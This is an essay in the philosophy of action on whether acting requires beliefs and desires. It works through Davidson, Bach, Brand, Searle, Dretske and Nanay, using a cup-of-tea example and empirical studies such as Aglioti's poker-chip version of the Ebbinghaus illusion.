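# Representation and trigger in the philosophy of action: whether acting requires beliefs and desires

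## The belief–desire account of action and what it leaves open

The philosophy of action is the branch of philosophy that studies what people and animals do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. Most philosophers in the field hold that actions have mental causes, but they disagree about what those causes consist of. The traditional answer is a pair of states, a belief and a desire. Kent Bach, in 1978, and Myles Brand, in 1984, divided the cause differently, into a representation that makes the action possible and something that sets the action going. Bence Nanay later used their division to argue that most simple actions need neither beliefs nor desires. ("Representation versus trigger" is a convenient label for the division, not an established name.)

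Nanay's *Motor Imagery and Action Execution* illustrates the issue with a small example. You are working with a cup of tea beside your keyboard. You want a sip, you believe that the tea is not too hot to drink and that it would quench your thirst, and you intend to drink some. You go on typing for a while anyway, and then you find yourself reaching for the cup.

### A desire, a belief and a "because"

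According to the belief–desire model, a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to get it together cause and explain every action. The model's best-known statement is Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson called this pair the agent's "primary reason". It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property.

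In the tea case, the property is quenching your thirst. You favour actions that have it, and you believe that reaching for this cup and drinking is one of them. Together, the two states show what favoured the reach from your point of view. In a later essay, Davidson wrote such pairs out as premises. The desire becomes a value judgement (it is desirable to quench my thirst), the belief becomes a factual premise (drinking this tea will quench it), and the conclusion is that drinking the tea is desirable. He claimed only that people have attitudes from which they could have reasoned this way, not that they go through the reasoning before they act.

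The words "under some description" matter because a desire can explain a movement under one description but not another. Suppose your sleeve sweeps a pencil off the desk as you reach for the tea. Your thirst explains the movement as reaching for the tea, but not as knocking the pencil to the floor, even though it was both.

Davidson used both terms broadly. His "pro attitudes" (favourable attitudes) include urges and passing fancies as well as settled values, and he listed knowing, perceiving, noticing and remembering as alternatives to believing. Showing that someone acted on an urge and a perception therefore does not refute his 1963 version. Stricter versions are more vulnerable to such cases. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends a version in which only beliefs and desires explain action, while intentions, feelings and moods either reduce to them or belong to another level of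 explanation.

In the early 1960s many philosophers rejected the claim that the belief–desire pair *causes* the action, because they thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. His opponents, among them Elizabeth Anscombe and A. I. Melden, thought that an explanation by reasons works more like an interpretation, which makes sense of an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but objected that the account is incomplete, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without doing it for that reason.

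Suppose you also want the cup away from the keyboard, in case it spills. You now have two reasons to reach for it, and the reach fits both, but you may have reached only because you were thirsty. Fit therefore cannot settle which reason you acted on. Davidson proposed that it is the one that caused the reach. He presented this as the best available account of the word "because", in the absence of a satisfactory rival, and it is probably fairest to read it that way and not as a proof.

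Davidson also had to answer widely accepted arguments that reasons cannot be causes. One was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to drink and drinking are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that connections of meaning hold between descriptions, not between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording, yet the fire still had a cause. Another argument was that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting tea with reaching for it. Davidson pointed out that anyone who watches a rock go through a window knows what broke it, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He held that some law must cover the case, but that it may be a law of physics or neurology not stated in terms of wants.

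Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause the movement *in the right way*, and by 1973 Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. A complete account of action must therefore also cover what happens between the reason and the movement.

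### What makes a movement an action

You act when you raise your arm to take a book from a high shelf, but not when your arm goes up because somebody lifts your wrist or because of a muscle spasm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces the subject with this contrast. The verb "to do" does not mark the difference, since people also "do" things like sneeze and blush, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

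Davidson held that an event is a person's action if the person does it intentionally under at least one description. If you drink from a cup without realizing it holds coffee, drinking the coffee is your action even though you didn't mean to drink any, because you intentionally drank what was in the cup, and that was the same event. If a colleague jogs your elbow and you spill the coffee, the spill is not your action, because you didn't do it intentionally under any description.

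The test works well for adult human cases. It is less convincing for Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table, whose behaviour is purposeful and in some low-level way active. The same doubt applies to a cat pouncing on a mouse or an infant reaching for a toy. If these are actions, and it is hard to see what else to call them, then either cats and infants have intentions or action does not always require intention.

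You perform some actions by doing something else. You quench your thirst by drinking, and you get the cup to your mouth by moving your arm, but you don't move your arm by doing anything else first. Arthur Danto called actions of this last kind "basic", and Davidson called them "primitive". Danto thought the basic action causes further, separate actions, while Davidson thought there is only one action, with many descriptions. When a queen kills the king by pouring poison into his ear, Davidson argued, she has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand. On either view, a theory of action need only explain what makes the movement of your arm an action, and can treat the rest as consequences.

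Davidson did not claim to have analysed the relation between an agent and a basic action. His essay on agency describes it only in terms of intention, which he left unanalysed there.

Bach and Brand took up the problem at this point. For Brand, as quoted in Robert Good's *The Question of Conation in Action Theory*, the fundamental question of action theory is what characteristics a mental event must have to be the proximate cause of an action. The proximate cause is the last mental link in the causal chain. We can call it the *immediate mental antecedent*, the mental state directly before or during a movement that makes the movement an action and not a mere bodily movement. Good reports that Wilfrid Sellars had already complained that "pro attitude" is too unspecific a term to pick out this state. Sellars's candidate was an intention to do something here and now.

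Nanay also traces his fundamental question to Brand, but he words it differently. He asks what mental state is present at the moment of execution that was absent a second before. Brand's question, as Good gives it, is about the kind of cause that an action requires, while Nanay's is about timing, so the two can have different answers. For example, you may have some grasp of where the cup stands the whole time you are typing. That grasp would not be the new mental state Nanay is looking for, but it could still be part of what makes your reach for the cup an action.

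### Representations and their direction of fit

A mental representation, in the sense that matters here, is a state that can be correct or incorrect. You may see the cup as nearer than it is, in which case your fingers close on air. A spasm cannot be mistaken about anything. Disorders of reaching give a clinical illustration. People with optic ataxia have difficulty with visually guided arm movements, and Nanay's view implies, according to Omoge, in *On the immediate mental antecedent of action*, that their perceptual systems produce the action-guiding representations incorrectly. (Omoge's complaint is that this needs a further explanation of *why* they come out wrong.)

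Beliefs and desires both have content, but they relate to the world in opposite ways. The standard illustration comes from Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, putting what it mentions into his basket. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If all goes well, the two lists end up with the same words. Suppose, though, that the shopper's list says butter and his basket contains margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he has to change the word.

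Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's record, ought to match the world. Desires and intentions are like the shopper's list, since the agent is to make the world match them. If the tea turns out to be scalding, your belief that it is drinkable is mistaken. If you have not yet taken a sip, your intention to take one is not mistaken, and you fulfil it by drinking.

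The idea of direction of fit is attractive, and Michael Smith later based a defence of desire on it, but Petersson finds it less informative than it looks. The directions cannot be directions of causation, because experience affects desires as well as beliefs, and both affect what people do. Nor is the difference simply that beliefs fade when the evidence goes against them while desires persist, since some desires also fade when their object is absent, as Hume observed. Direction of fit also requires content, which will matter a good deal for the trigger. Both lists in Anscombe's example have words on them, and a state with no content could neither match the world nor fail to match it.

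### Intending to drink, and drinking now

Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires, but they involve more commitment, because intending to do something means being settled on doing it. If you know there is only one cup of tea, you can rationally want both to drink it and to leave it for a visitor, but you cannot rationally intend both. Accounts of action that give intentions a separate role have largely replaced the early belief–desire versions of the causal theory. Davidson himself conceded by 1978 that a person can intend to build a squirrel house without ever starting to build it, so an intention must be a state of some kind and not just a way of describing what someone does.

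Many philosophers distinguish *distal* intentions, which are intentions to act later, from *proximal* intentions, which are intentions to act now. The terms are Alfred Mele's, and John Searle draws a similar contrast between "prior intention" and "intention in action". On the usual view, a distal intention ends deliberation and helps you coordinate the action with your other plans, while a proximal intention starts the movement and keeps it going until the action is complete.

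This suggests a quick answer to the puzzle about the tea. You had a distal intention while you typed, and you reached when you acquired a proximal one. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the proximal intention arose at that moment. Nanay makes the same point when he says that, in Mele's terms, the question about triggering is the question of how distal intentions give rise to proximal ones.

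Another response is to deny that there are two kinds of intention. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, considers someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, if they have kept track of the time, they will express the same intention by saying that they intend to raise it now. The intention gains motivational force because they realise that the time has come, so no second state is needed. This seems a good account of intentions that have a date. Your intention to drink the tea has no date, so there is no set moment for you to notice. Even for dated intentions, Brozzo leaves open how exactly the intention initiates movement.

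### The second before the reach

You had the desire, the belief and the distal intention one second before you reached, but you also had them a minute earlier, while you were typing. So those three states alone cannot explain why you reached when you did.

A defender of the belief–desire model could answer that the states changed, since thirst grows and perhaps yours passed some threshold. That may fully explain some cases. But it means that having the right desire and belief is not enough for action, and it adds a threshold that the model does not describe. The answer also seems strained for cases where nothing much seems to build up and you just reach out your hand between one sentence and the next.

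Davidson recognized that a want does not fix when someone will act, because any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy it. He also accepted that a standing state can cause an event only if another event comes first, and he could often name one. A driver, for example, signals when he notices his turn coming up. But Davidson allowed that sometimes we cannot say why we acted when we did, and he compared such cases to the collapse of a bridge with a structural defect, where we are sure something set off the collapse but do not know what. Ten years later he went further, objecting to a proposed law of action on the grounds that all its conditions, including the want and the belief, might hold and yet "fail to ignite an action", because the agent might never put the want and the belief together.

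This suggests that people ask three different questions about the reach, and that the belief–desire model was designed to answer only one. Your thirst may still have been your reason for reaching.

The belief–desire model was built to explain what you act *for*. If you reached for the cup to get a drink, not to protect the keyboard, it is at least natural to cite a desire and a belief. A second question is what makes the action possible. However thirsty you are, you cannot take hold of the cup unless something in you registers roughly where it is and how wide it is compared with your grip. Nanay argues that perceptual states he calls "pragmatic representations" do this, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Between Perception and Action*. A third question is what starts the action, given that you could have performed it, and had reason to, for several minutes.

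A single state, a proximal intention, might represent the cup, move the arm and include your reason for acting, if we describe it richly enough. Brand thought that even within such an intention we should distinguish a cognitive component from a conative one, which moves the agent to act.

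## How Bach and Brand split the cause of action in two

Bach and Brand both accepted that actions have mental causes, and both wanted to repair Davidson's account of those causes rather than replace it. Bach thought the account left out how people carry an action through once they have begun, while Brand thought nobody had explained what gets them to begin. Because they were addressing different problems, their two divisions of the cause are less alike than they look.

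### Bach's cycle of representations

Bach's article "A Representational Theory of Action" (1978) starts from things people do without deciding to, like scratching an itch, doodling or tying a shoelace. He called these "minimal actions" and thought that simpler animals are capable of no others (Vidal i Perera, *Passive Actions*, 2018). If every action had to begin with a conscious intention, minimal actions would not be actions. Bach also had an objection that applies to deliberate actions. An intention to pour the tea may start you pouring, but you still have to do the rest of the pouring, and you can do it carefully or sloppily with the same intention.

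Bach answered both problems by proposing that every action involves "executive representations", which come in two kinds. An *effective* representation is of a movement to be made. A *receptive* representation is of a movement as it is happening. Yashin (2023), in *The Structure of Agentive Awareness in Kent Bach's Representational Theory of Action*, gives Bach's formulas for the two as "*e* to occur" and "*e* occurring". They form a cycle in which an effective representation causes a bit of movement, the movement causes a receptive representation, and this causes the next effective representation, until the action is complete.

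In Bach's example, a man opening a door sees that it is closed and represents his arm reaching for the knob. As he sees and feels his hand getting close, he represents his fingers grasping the knob, and when he feels the contact, he represents his wrist turning. When he hears the latch click and feels the door give, he represents his arm pushing. His practical knowledge of doors and arms connects these steps, and he doesn't have to reason from one to the next.

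Bach described executive representations as sensuous, not as sentences in the head, so an effective representation is something like the feel of a movement before you make it. You can have these representations without thinking about them. When you scratch your back, you feel where the itch is and where your fingers are going, but your mind may be on something else.

The cycle lets Bach reply to Davidson's case of the unnerved climber that the climber did not act, because he never represented loosening his grip as a movement to be made. The solution is neat but depends heavily on the idea of an effective representation, which Bach admitted he could not define without circularity. He could not define it as a representation that produces the movement it represents, because sometimes no movement follows (someone may be holding your arm down). He could not define it by its content either, since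 you can represent the same turn of the wrist as a movement to be made or as one that is happening.

### Acting without feedback

Yashin's main objection concerns the receptive half. Some people have lost all feeling in their limbs because of damage to sensory nerves, a condition called deafferentation. When blindfolded, they get no information about where their arms are. If every action needs a receptive representation, nothing they do with their arms in this state is an action.

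The experiments that Yashin cites make this hard to believe. In 1982 Rothwell and colleagues described a man without sensation in his limbs who could draw figures in the air with his finger without looking. In 1996 Nougier and colleagues showed such patients a target, blindfolded them, and had them point at it several times, lowering the arm after each attempt. The patients were less accurate than with their eyes open and drifted further off with each attempt, but they could do the task. They seemed to work out how far to raise the arm from its starting position rather than steer it towards a remembered place. These people understood an instruction, wanted to follow it and more or less did, which is surely enough for action.

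Yashin's proposed repair requires an action to have either a receptive representation or a prior intention, and the patients who pointed had a prior intention. But the repair also implies that a blindfolded patient cannot perform *minimal* actions, and one of Yashin's own cases makes that seem doubtful. Cole and colleagues (2002) watched a patient retell the plot of a film. He announced that he was about to start gesturing, but he had already been gesturing for some time, in step with his story, and could not have known it. Yashin would not count the early gestures as minimal actions, because the man was not aware of them. It seems at least as natural to say that he was gesturing all along, and that awareness is not what makes a movement an action.

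The effective half has a similar difficulty. Vidal i Perera describes an experiment by Anthony Marcel in which people could not see their right arm and vibration gave them a false sense of its position. They had to move the hand to a target. The arm seemed to be in a position from which they would need to move it anticlockwise, and they reported intending to do that. But they moved it clockwise, which was correct, so the representation they were conscious of did not guide the arm.

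Bach could reply that the effective representation is some other, unconscious state. Joëlle Proust reads him roughly this way, taking effective representations to be motor commands and receptive ones to be the sensory feedback that the brain uses to correct the movement. The cycle can then still serve as a sketch of motor control, but Bach has to give up his view that an action differs from other behaviour partly in how the agent experiences it.

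Bach's division does not line up with the one between a representation and a trigger, because he gives no role to a trigger without content. Nanay assumes in *Between Perception and Action* that the two divisions do line up, but he says that he is setting aside the specifics, which matter here. A receptive representation is of a movement that has already begun. An effective representation moves the agent, but it also has content, because it is *of* a reach or a turn of the wrist. In the door example, the click of the latch sets off the push, and hearing the click is a representation too.

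Bach also doesn't fully explain what starts the first cycle. He allowed that an intention sometimes does, but people perform minimal actions without forming an intention. Nor does an itch alone explain why you scratch, since at other times you feel one just like it and leave it alone.

### The man who does not jump

Brand began from this sort of gap. In *Intending and Acting* (1984), he adopted Sellars's proposal that the proximate cause of action is an intending to do something here and now, which Brand called "immediate intention". Robert Audi quotes the passage in his essay in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997). But naming this cause left open what goes on in someone who has an immediate intention. The best attempt Brand could find to explain this was Hector-Neri Castañeda's.

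In *Thinking and Doing* (1975), Castañeda proposed that what you intend is a "practition", which he wrote as "I (to) jump". Philosophers had mostly assumed it was a proposition, such as "I will jump". The "to" joins subject and predicate in a practical way, whereas "will" only describes. In his theory, focusing on yourself and on jumping produces the practition in your mind. You then think it *endorsingly*, and unless something prevents it, the endorsement triggers the bodily mechanisms involved in jumping.

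Brand objected with a case that Good reports from two articles, published in 1979 and 1980, that the book built on. The argument has the following steps.

1. The proximate cause of an intentional action is a mental event, the agent's intending to do that thing here and now.
2. On Castañeda's account, this event consists in the agent's focusing on himself performing the action.
3. Imagine a man in a room where he could jump up and touch the ceiling. He focuses on himself doing exactly that, and he stays where he is.
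4. So focusing on yourself performing an action is not enough to bring the action about, even when you have the opportunity.
5. The proximate cause must therefore contain something further, which moves the agent to act.

This further element is Brand's *conative* component (the word comes from the Latin for trying), and the focusing belongs to the cognitive one.

Steps 3 and 4 are very plausible, since someone can stand at the edge of a cold swimming pool and vividly picture jumping without doing it. Step 5 needs more support. The case shows that the man lacks something, but not what he lacks. He may have no desire to touch the ceiling, in which case Davidson's account already covers him. Or he may be *imagining* the jump rather than *intending* it, and these may be entirely different attitudes. Supposing that it is raining also differs from believing that it is, yet few philosophers would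 now describe the belief as a supposition with an extra ingredient. Brand's conclusion requires the missing item and the cognitive one to be components of the same mental event, which the ceiling case doesn't show by itself.

Good attacks step 2. Castañeda distinguished producing a practition from endorsing it, so he never claimed that focusing is enough. The man in the room has the practition "I (to) jump" in mind but does not endorse it. Good says you can endorse the proposition "I will jump" without jumping, but you cannot endorse the practition without jumping unless something goes wrong. If that is right, Castañeda had already supplied what Brand was asking for.

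Good's correction of Brand seems fair, but Good concedes the main point, that the cause of an action must include more than attention to the act. It is also unclear how much the word "endorse" tells us. We know mainly that endorsement triggers the action, and we already knew that about the conative component. Suppose the man jumps after thinking about it for a minute. He jumped then because he endorsed the practition then, and we can still ask why he endorsed it then and not earlier.

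Castañeda and Brand still disagree about what moves you to act. For Castañeda, your endorsement of a thought moves you, and the thought has a special form suited to producing action. Without a thought to endorse, nothing could move you. Brand took the conative component to be non-cognitive, which at least suggests that it could be understood separately from the cognitive one.

### What Brand tells us about the conative component

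Brand says little about the conative component. He describes it as non-cognitive, as involving a kind of "self-pushing", and as moving the agent to act. This description gives the component's role without saying what fills it, and leaves open whether the component has any content. "Non-cognitive" could mean that it represents nothing, or only that it is not like a belief. A desire to touch the ceiling is non-cognitive in the weaker sense, but it is still a desire *for* something.

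Brand hoped that psychologists could fill in the details, and he thought the most promising work was John Atkinson and David Birch's *The Dynamics of Action* (1970). To explain why people change from one activity to another, Atkinson and Birch assumed that a person has many tendencies at once and does whatever the dominant one inclines them to do, until another overtakes it. Their approach fits the tea example, in which you change from typing to drinking, better than most of what philosophers were offering.

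But Atkinson and Birch also held that the content of a thought can strengthen a tendency, so that thinking about eating steak strengthens the tendency to eat it. Brand strongly objected that merely contemplating something does not move anyone to act.

Here he seems to go further than his own example allows. The man who pictures the jump and stays put shows that contemplation isn't sufficient for jumping, but he might still be somewhat closer to jumping than if he were thinking about his tax return. A thought could strengthen a tendency without making it dominant, and an observer couldn't distinguish that thought from one that did nothing.

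The episode also helps explain Peter Slezak's criticism. Brand's subtitle was *Toward a Naturalized Action Theory*, and he meant a theory continuous with scientific psychology. Slezak argued in 1987 and again in 1989 that Brand's naturalism was still governed by folk psychology, the everyday scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions. Brand's treatment of Atkinson and Birch seems to fit that criticism. He had concluded from an imagined case that intending must include a conative component, turned to the psychologists to learn about it, and then rejected part of their theory because it conflicted with his sense of what moves people.

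A defender of Brand could say that an inquiry has to begin with some description of its subject, and that "whatever moves people to act" assumes very little. That seems right about the question, but it is a less convincing defense of the assumption that the answer will be a component of an *intention*, an everyday notion that psychologists might turn out not to need.

Audi gives the simplest answer, that the conative part of an intention is a want. He analyses intending to do something as wanting to do it and believing that one will, or at least that one probably will. For example, a hungry person who unexpectedly sees some attractive hors d'oeuvres at once both wants and intends to take some. Every intention involves a want, he says, though we can want things without intending to do anything about them. This makes the conative component unmysterious, and it certainly has content. But wants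 can last a long time without leading to action, as your thirst does while you type. Audi left open whether the want in an intention has to reach some minimum strength.

Brand kept working on the problem in "Proximate Causation of Action" (1989) and "Intention and Intentional Action" (1997), his contribution to Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's collection. In the 1997 paper he still held that immediately intending is a complex event of which only a part is cognitive, but he now took the cognitive content to be a plan. He also said that an intention becomes immediate when the agent is aware that now is the time to act.

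This last idea fits awkwardly with the ceiling case. Awareness that now is the time is cognitive. Suppose the man has been meaning to touch the ceiling and becomes aware that now is the time. If he could still fail to jump, the awareness is not what moves him, and we still need to explain what does. If he could not fail to jump, then a representation triggered the action, and it is no longer clear why Brand needs a non-cognitive part.

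The 1997 essay is more informative about the cognitive side. In it, Brand argued against the "Simple View", which holds that you do something intentionally only if you intended to do it. Michael Bratman had attacked this view with a story about a man who plays two video games at once, firing a missile at a target in each. The games are linked, and if both missiles are about to hit, both games shut down. The man knows this, but he thinks that playing both improves his chances of hitting one target. He intentionally hits target 1. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2 as well, although he knew he couldn't hit both. Bratman concluded that the player intended only something like trying to hit each target.

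Brand thought that this argument failed but that its conclusion was true. The argument requires that we can always combine two intentions into one, and Brand pointed out that we can't. Someone who wants to rub their stomach clockwise and their head anticlockwise, for example, should keep the two plans separate. He thought a more modest version of the principle would still cover the video games. So even on the cognitive side, Brand did not think that the plan simply has the action as its content. A person can do something intentionally when what they had in mind was, strictly, something else.

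### Searle's single state

John Searle's *Intentionality* appeared in 1983, a year before Brand's book. Searle holds that every action involves an intention in action, which accompanies the movement, but that many actions lack a prior intention. Someone thinking about a philosophical problem may suddenly get up and pace about the room without first forming an intention to do so. Someone driving to the office may shift from second to third gear without having thought about it beforehand.

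The two intentions also have different contents. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, explains that, for Searle, a prior intention represents the whole action, while an intention in action presents only the bodily movement. Both refer to themselves. When you raise your arm, your intention in action is that your arm should go up *because of this very intention*, so if a friend lifts your arm at that moment, the intention is unfulfilled even though your arm goes up.

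Pacherie treats Searle's distinction as very close to Bach's and Brand's, and for her purposes it is. All of them separate what you intend ahead of time from whatever is at work while you move. Brand also divides the intention that is at work while you move, but Searle does not. Searle's intention in action both represents the movement and causes it. On his view, the man under the ceiling has only a thought about jumping and no intention in action at all, rather than an intention in action with a missing component.

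Two old observations support the existence of such a state. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm who closed his eyes and, when asked, tried to raise it. Someone was holding the arm still, and when the patient opened his eyes he was surprised that it had not moved. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced the opposite result by stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode. His patients felt their hands move but had no experience of acting. Searle can say that James's patient had an intention in action but did not move, while Penfield's patients moved without any such intention.

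But neither observation shows that the state is indivisible. The content of an intention in action includes a claim about what the intention causes, but including that claim does not make it true. Writing "this note will make you stand up" on a note does not give the note the power to make anyone stand up. So we can still distinguish what an intention in action represents from its power to move the arm. Searle could accept this distinction and call the representation and the power two features of one state. Brand could say that the power to move the arm is what he meant by the conative component. To decide between these views, we would need evidence about whether either feature can occur without the other.

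Vidal i Perera worries instead that representing a movement does not settle which action you are performing, since you can make the same movement in many different actions. She also thinks Searle gets some of the experience of acting wrong. When she brakes at a red light, it seems to her that the light makes her brake, not that an intention makes her leg move.

McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, argues that an action can begin without a new state appearing. Suppose someone at the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. According to Searle, the green light leads this prior intention to start generating intentions in action, whose objects are the movements of her legs. Brian O'Shaughnessy had pointed out that halfway across, she also still intends to get to the other side. Searle replied that this is what remains of the prior intention, which shrinks as she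 goes. McDowell finds this account needlessly complicated. On his view, she has one intention throughout, to cross the street. It becomes an intention in action when its time comes, provided that she knows the time has come, hasn't forgotten or changed her mind, and is free to move. As she crosses, she carries out more and more of it.

McDowell's account is attractively simple, but like Brozzo's, it does not cover the tea example, where nothing corresponds to the green light. Even at the kerb, a pedestrian may see the light change and still mean to cross, but stand there for two more seconds to finish a text message. McDowell could say that she has briefly changed her mind, but that seems forced.

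### Triggers in psychology and in Dretske

Two other theories from the 1980s also involve triggers and are easy to confuse with Brand's. The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice published the first in 1986, after circulating it in 1980. They wanted to explain how people manage routine activities with little attention, and why they sometimes slip up. In their model, a person has many learned *action schemas*, which are something like programs for typing, pouring or reaching. Each schema has a level of activation that rises when circumstances match its *trigger conditions* and falls when a competing schema inhibits it. A schema takes control of behaviour when its activation passes a threshold. Where routine isn't enough, a supervisory system can raise one schema's activation or lower another's.

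Here is how the model might handle your cup of tea. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 0.7.

| Influence on the schema for reaching | Mid-sentence | Sentence finished |
|---|---|---|
| Match with trigger conditions (cup in view, within reach) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Thirst | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Inhibition from the typing schema | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total activation | 0.4 | 0.8 |

While you are typing the sentence, you can see the cup and are thirsty, but the schema for reaching stays below the threshold. When you finish the sentence, the typing schema stops inhibiting it, and you reach. You are no thirstier than before and have learned nothing new about the cup. If you had instead decided to drink in mid-sentence, the supervisory system might have added 0.4 to the reaching schema's activation and produced the same total.

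Norman and Shallice's "trigger conditions" are circumstances that a schema responds to, and in the example they hold the whole time, so they are not triggers in Brand's sense. The action starts when an inhibition ends, and the end of an inhibition isn't *about* anything and is not a component of an intention. The model is closer to Atkinson and Birch's than to Brand's. It also allows perception alone to set off an action when the supervisory system is weak. Shallice later used this to explain utilization behaviour, in which patients with brain damage pick up and use objects in front of them without being asked.

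The other theory is Fred Dretske's, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske distinguished two things we might want to know when we ask why something happened. Suppose the temperature in a room drops and the furnace comes on. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, the event that set the process off. But we might also ask why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than opening the garage door. It does so because an electrician wired the thermostat to the furnace. That is the *structuring cause*, which explains why one kind of event leads to the other.

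Dretske thought that what a mental state represents helps explain behavior as a structuring cause. When an animal learns to flee at the sight of a hawk, a state in its brain comes to control fleeing partly because that state indicates hawks. The sight of a hawk then triggers a particular escape.

Dretske's distinction between structuring and triggering causes does not match the distinction between the representational component and Brand's conative one. A structuring cause usually lies in the past. The electrician may have retired years ago, whereas you need to represent where the cup is at the time you reach for it. A triggering cause can be any event that sets a process off, inside or outside the agent, and may well be a representation. In Bach's example, the click of the latch triggers the push in Dretske's sense, through the man's hearing it.

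Finding the triggering cause of an action doesn't answer Brand's question either. Perhaps typing a full stop triggered your reach for the tea. But you had already typed a dozen full stops while thirsty and with the cup in view, and each time you went straight on to the next sentence.

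## The representation that makes an action possible

To lift the cup of tea, you have to register its weight as well as its position and width, or you will not pull with the right force. Nanay's *pragmatic representations* represent all three properties, and they correspond to Brand's cognitive component.

*Action-properties* are the properties an agent must represent to perform an action. They relate the object to the agent. To grip a cup, you must represent its width relative to the span of your grip, rather than its width in centimetres, so a child and an adult who reach for the same cup represent different action-properties. These are still properties of the cup, not of the hand or the movement. Henri Poincaré had proposed that to locate an object is to represent the movements that would take you to it, and Bach's effective representations are also of movements. Nanay replies that representing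 a reach normally presupposes representing the thing you reach for, but not the other way round.

Pragmatic representations are usually unconscious, and they leave out much of what you may be aware of, including the purpose of your action. Suppose you are in a freezing waiting room and go to turn on the heater. You may see its knob as the thing that will bring warmth, but on Nanay's view your pragmatic representation includes the knob's size, shape and position and nothing about warmth. Similarly, if pressing Enter will wipe your hard drive, the key may look frightening, but the representation that guides your finger is the same as on any other day.

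### What is true by definition

Nanay himself says it is true by definition that nobody can act without a pragmatic representation. The definition of action-properties likewise rules out counterexamples. If you throw a ball as far as you can, you need to represent its weight but not a place where it should land. This doesn't count against the claim, because the landing place is not an action-property of that throw.

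Nanay concedes that spontaneous blinking and swallowing, which some people would count as actions, may involve no representation of the world. If so, their immediate mental antecedent has only a conative component. Strictly, then, the definition guarantees only that *if* an action's antecedent includes a representation, that representation is a pragmatic one.

Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, mention a robot that can pick up a cup. We could deny that the robot acts, accept that it has mental states, or conclude that action does not require mental states. They leave the question open. The robot also needs to register where the cup is and how wide it is, so needing this information does not by itself show that anything mental is involved.

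Nanay's substantive claim is that pragmatic representations are *perceptual* states. If this is true, perception can guide your hand directly when you reach for a cup, without a belief about where the cup is. He limits the claim to bodily actions, because a mental action such as silently reciting a poem requires knowing the lines, which is not perceiving. He also limits it to basic actions, because an action such as finishing a book consists of many smaller actions and has no single immediate mental antecedent.

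### The argument from the basketball

When you chase a mosquito round a hotel room, whatever guides your hand has to keep up with the insect from moment to moment. This suggests that seeing the mosquito guides your hand, though Nanay admits that seeing might instead very quickly produce a non-perceptual state that does the guiding. He argues against this possibility with a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and throw a basketball at a basket. They miss to the left at first, but after a number of throws they learn to hit it. When they take off the goggles, they miss again until several more throws correct their aim.

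The argument concerns the stage after the goggles have come off.

1. Suppose that a non-perceptual state guides the throw, and that the thrower forms it at least partly on the basis of perceiving the basket.
2. This guiding state changes as she practises. It represents the basket's location wrongly at first and more or less correctly by the end.
3. Her conscious perception of the basket does not change, and neither do her beliefs about where it is.
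4. So the guiding state cannot depend on her conscious perception alone, or it would have stayed the same too.
5. Her beliefs and other conscious states cannot explain the change either, since they have not changed.
6. Some further unconscious state might explain it, but our only reason to posit that state would be to save the supposition in step 1.
7. It is therefore better to take the guiding state to be perceptual itself. The thrower has two perceptual states of the basket, a conscious one that stays the same and an unconscious one that changes.

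Someone might object to step 3 that she does acquire the belief that she has just missed. Nanay replies that she has this belief after the first throw, yet the second throw normally misses just as badly. This reply is fair, but after five misses to the same side she may well believe something new about how to aim.

Step 4 looks weaker. Suppose you hire a car with very sensitive brakes. The first few times you stop, you press too hard, but by the fourth junction you are stopping smoothly. The road looks the same and you judge distances as before, but you have learned how hard to press for a given distance. The thrower may likewise have learned how to throw at a basket that looks to be in a given place. Her guiding state could then depend on her conscious perception alone, but in a new way, and there would be no contradiction. She may never even have misrepresented the basket's location, which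 would undermine step 2 as well.

Step 6 appeals to economy, but the difference is small, since Nanay posits one unconscious state and his opponent posits two. The opponent can add that, as Nanay stresses, much visual processing happens after the retina, so an extra unconscious state should not seem very unusual.

### Grasping and the Ebbinghaus illusion

The basketball example depends on distorting goggles, which people rarely wear, so Nanay also uses visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger among small discs than among large ones. In 1995, Aglioti and colleagues built a version out of poker chips and asked people to judge the chips' sizes and to pick them up. For each reach, they measured the widest gap between finger and thumb, which normally increases with the size of the object. The illusion seemed to affect people's judgements much more than their grip. On Nanay's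 interpretation, people consciously see the chip as one size while their pragmatic representation attributes a different, more accurate size to it.

The result became famous as support for David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's hypothesis that the brain has two visual streams, one for recognizing things and one for controlling movement. Nanay's argument here requires that a person's grip can fail to match what they consciously perceive, but it does not rely on the two-stream hypothesis.

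The illusion's effects on grip and judgement differ less than many readers of the 1995 experiment supposed. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions in grasping* points out that in Aglioti's data the effect on grip was about 65 per cent of the effect on judgement. The remaining difference may be due to how Aglioti measured judgements. People compared two chips directly, one among small chips and one among large, but picked up only one chip at a time. Direct comparison makes the illusion about 50 per cent stronger than judging each chip separately.

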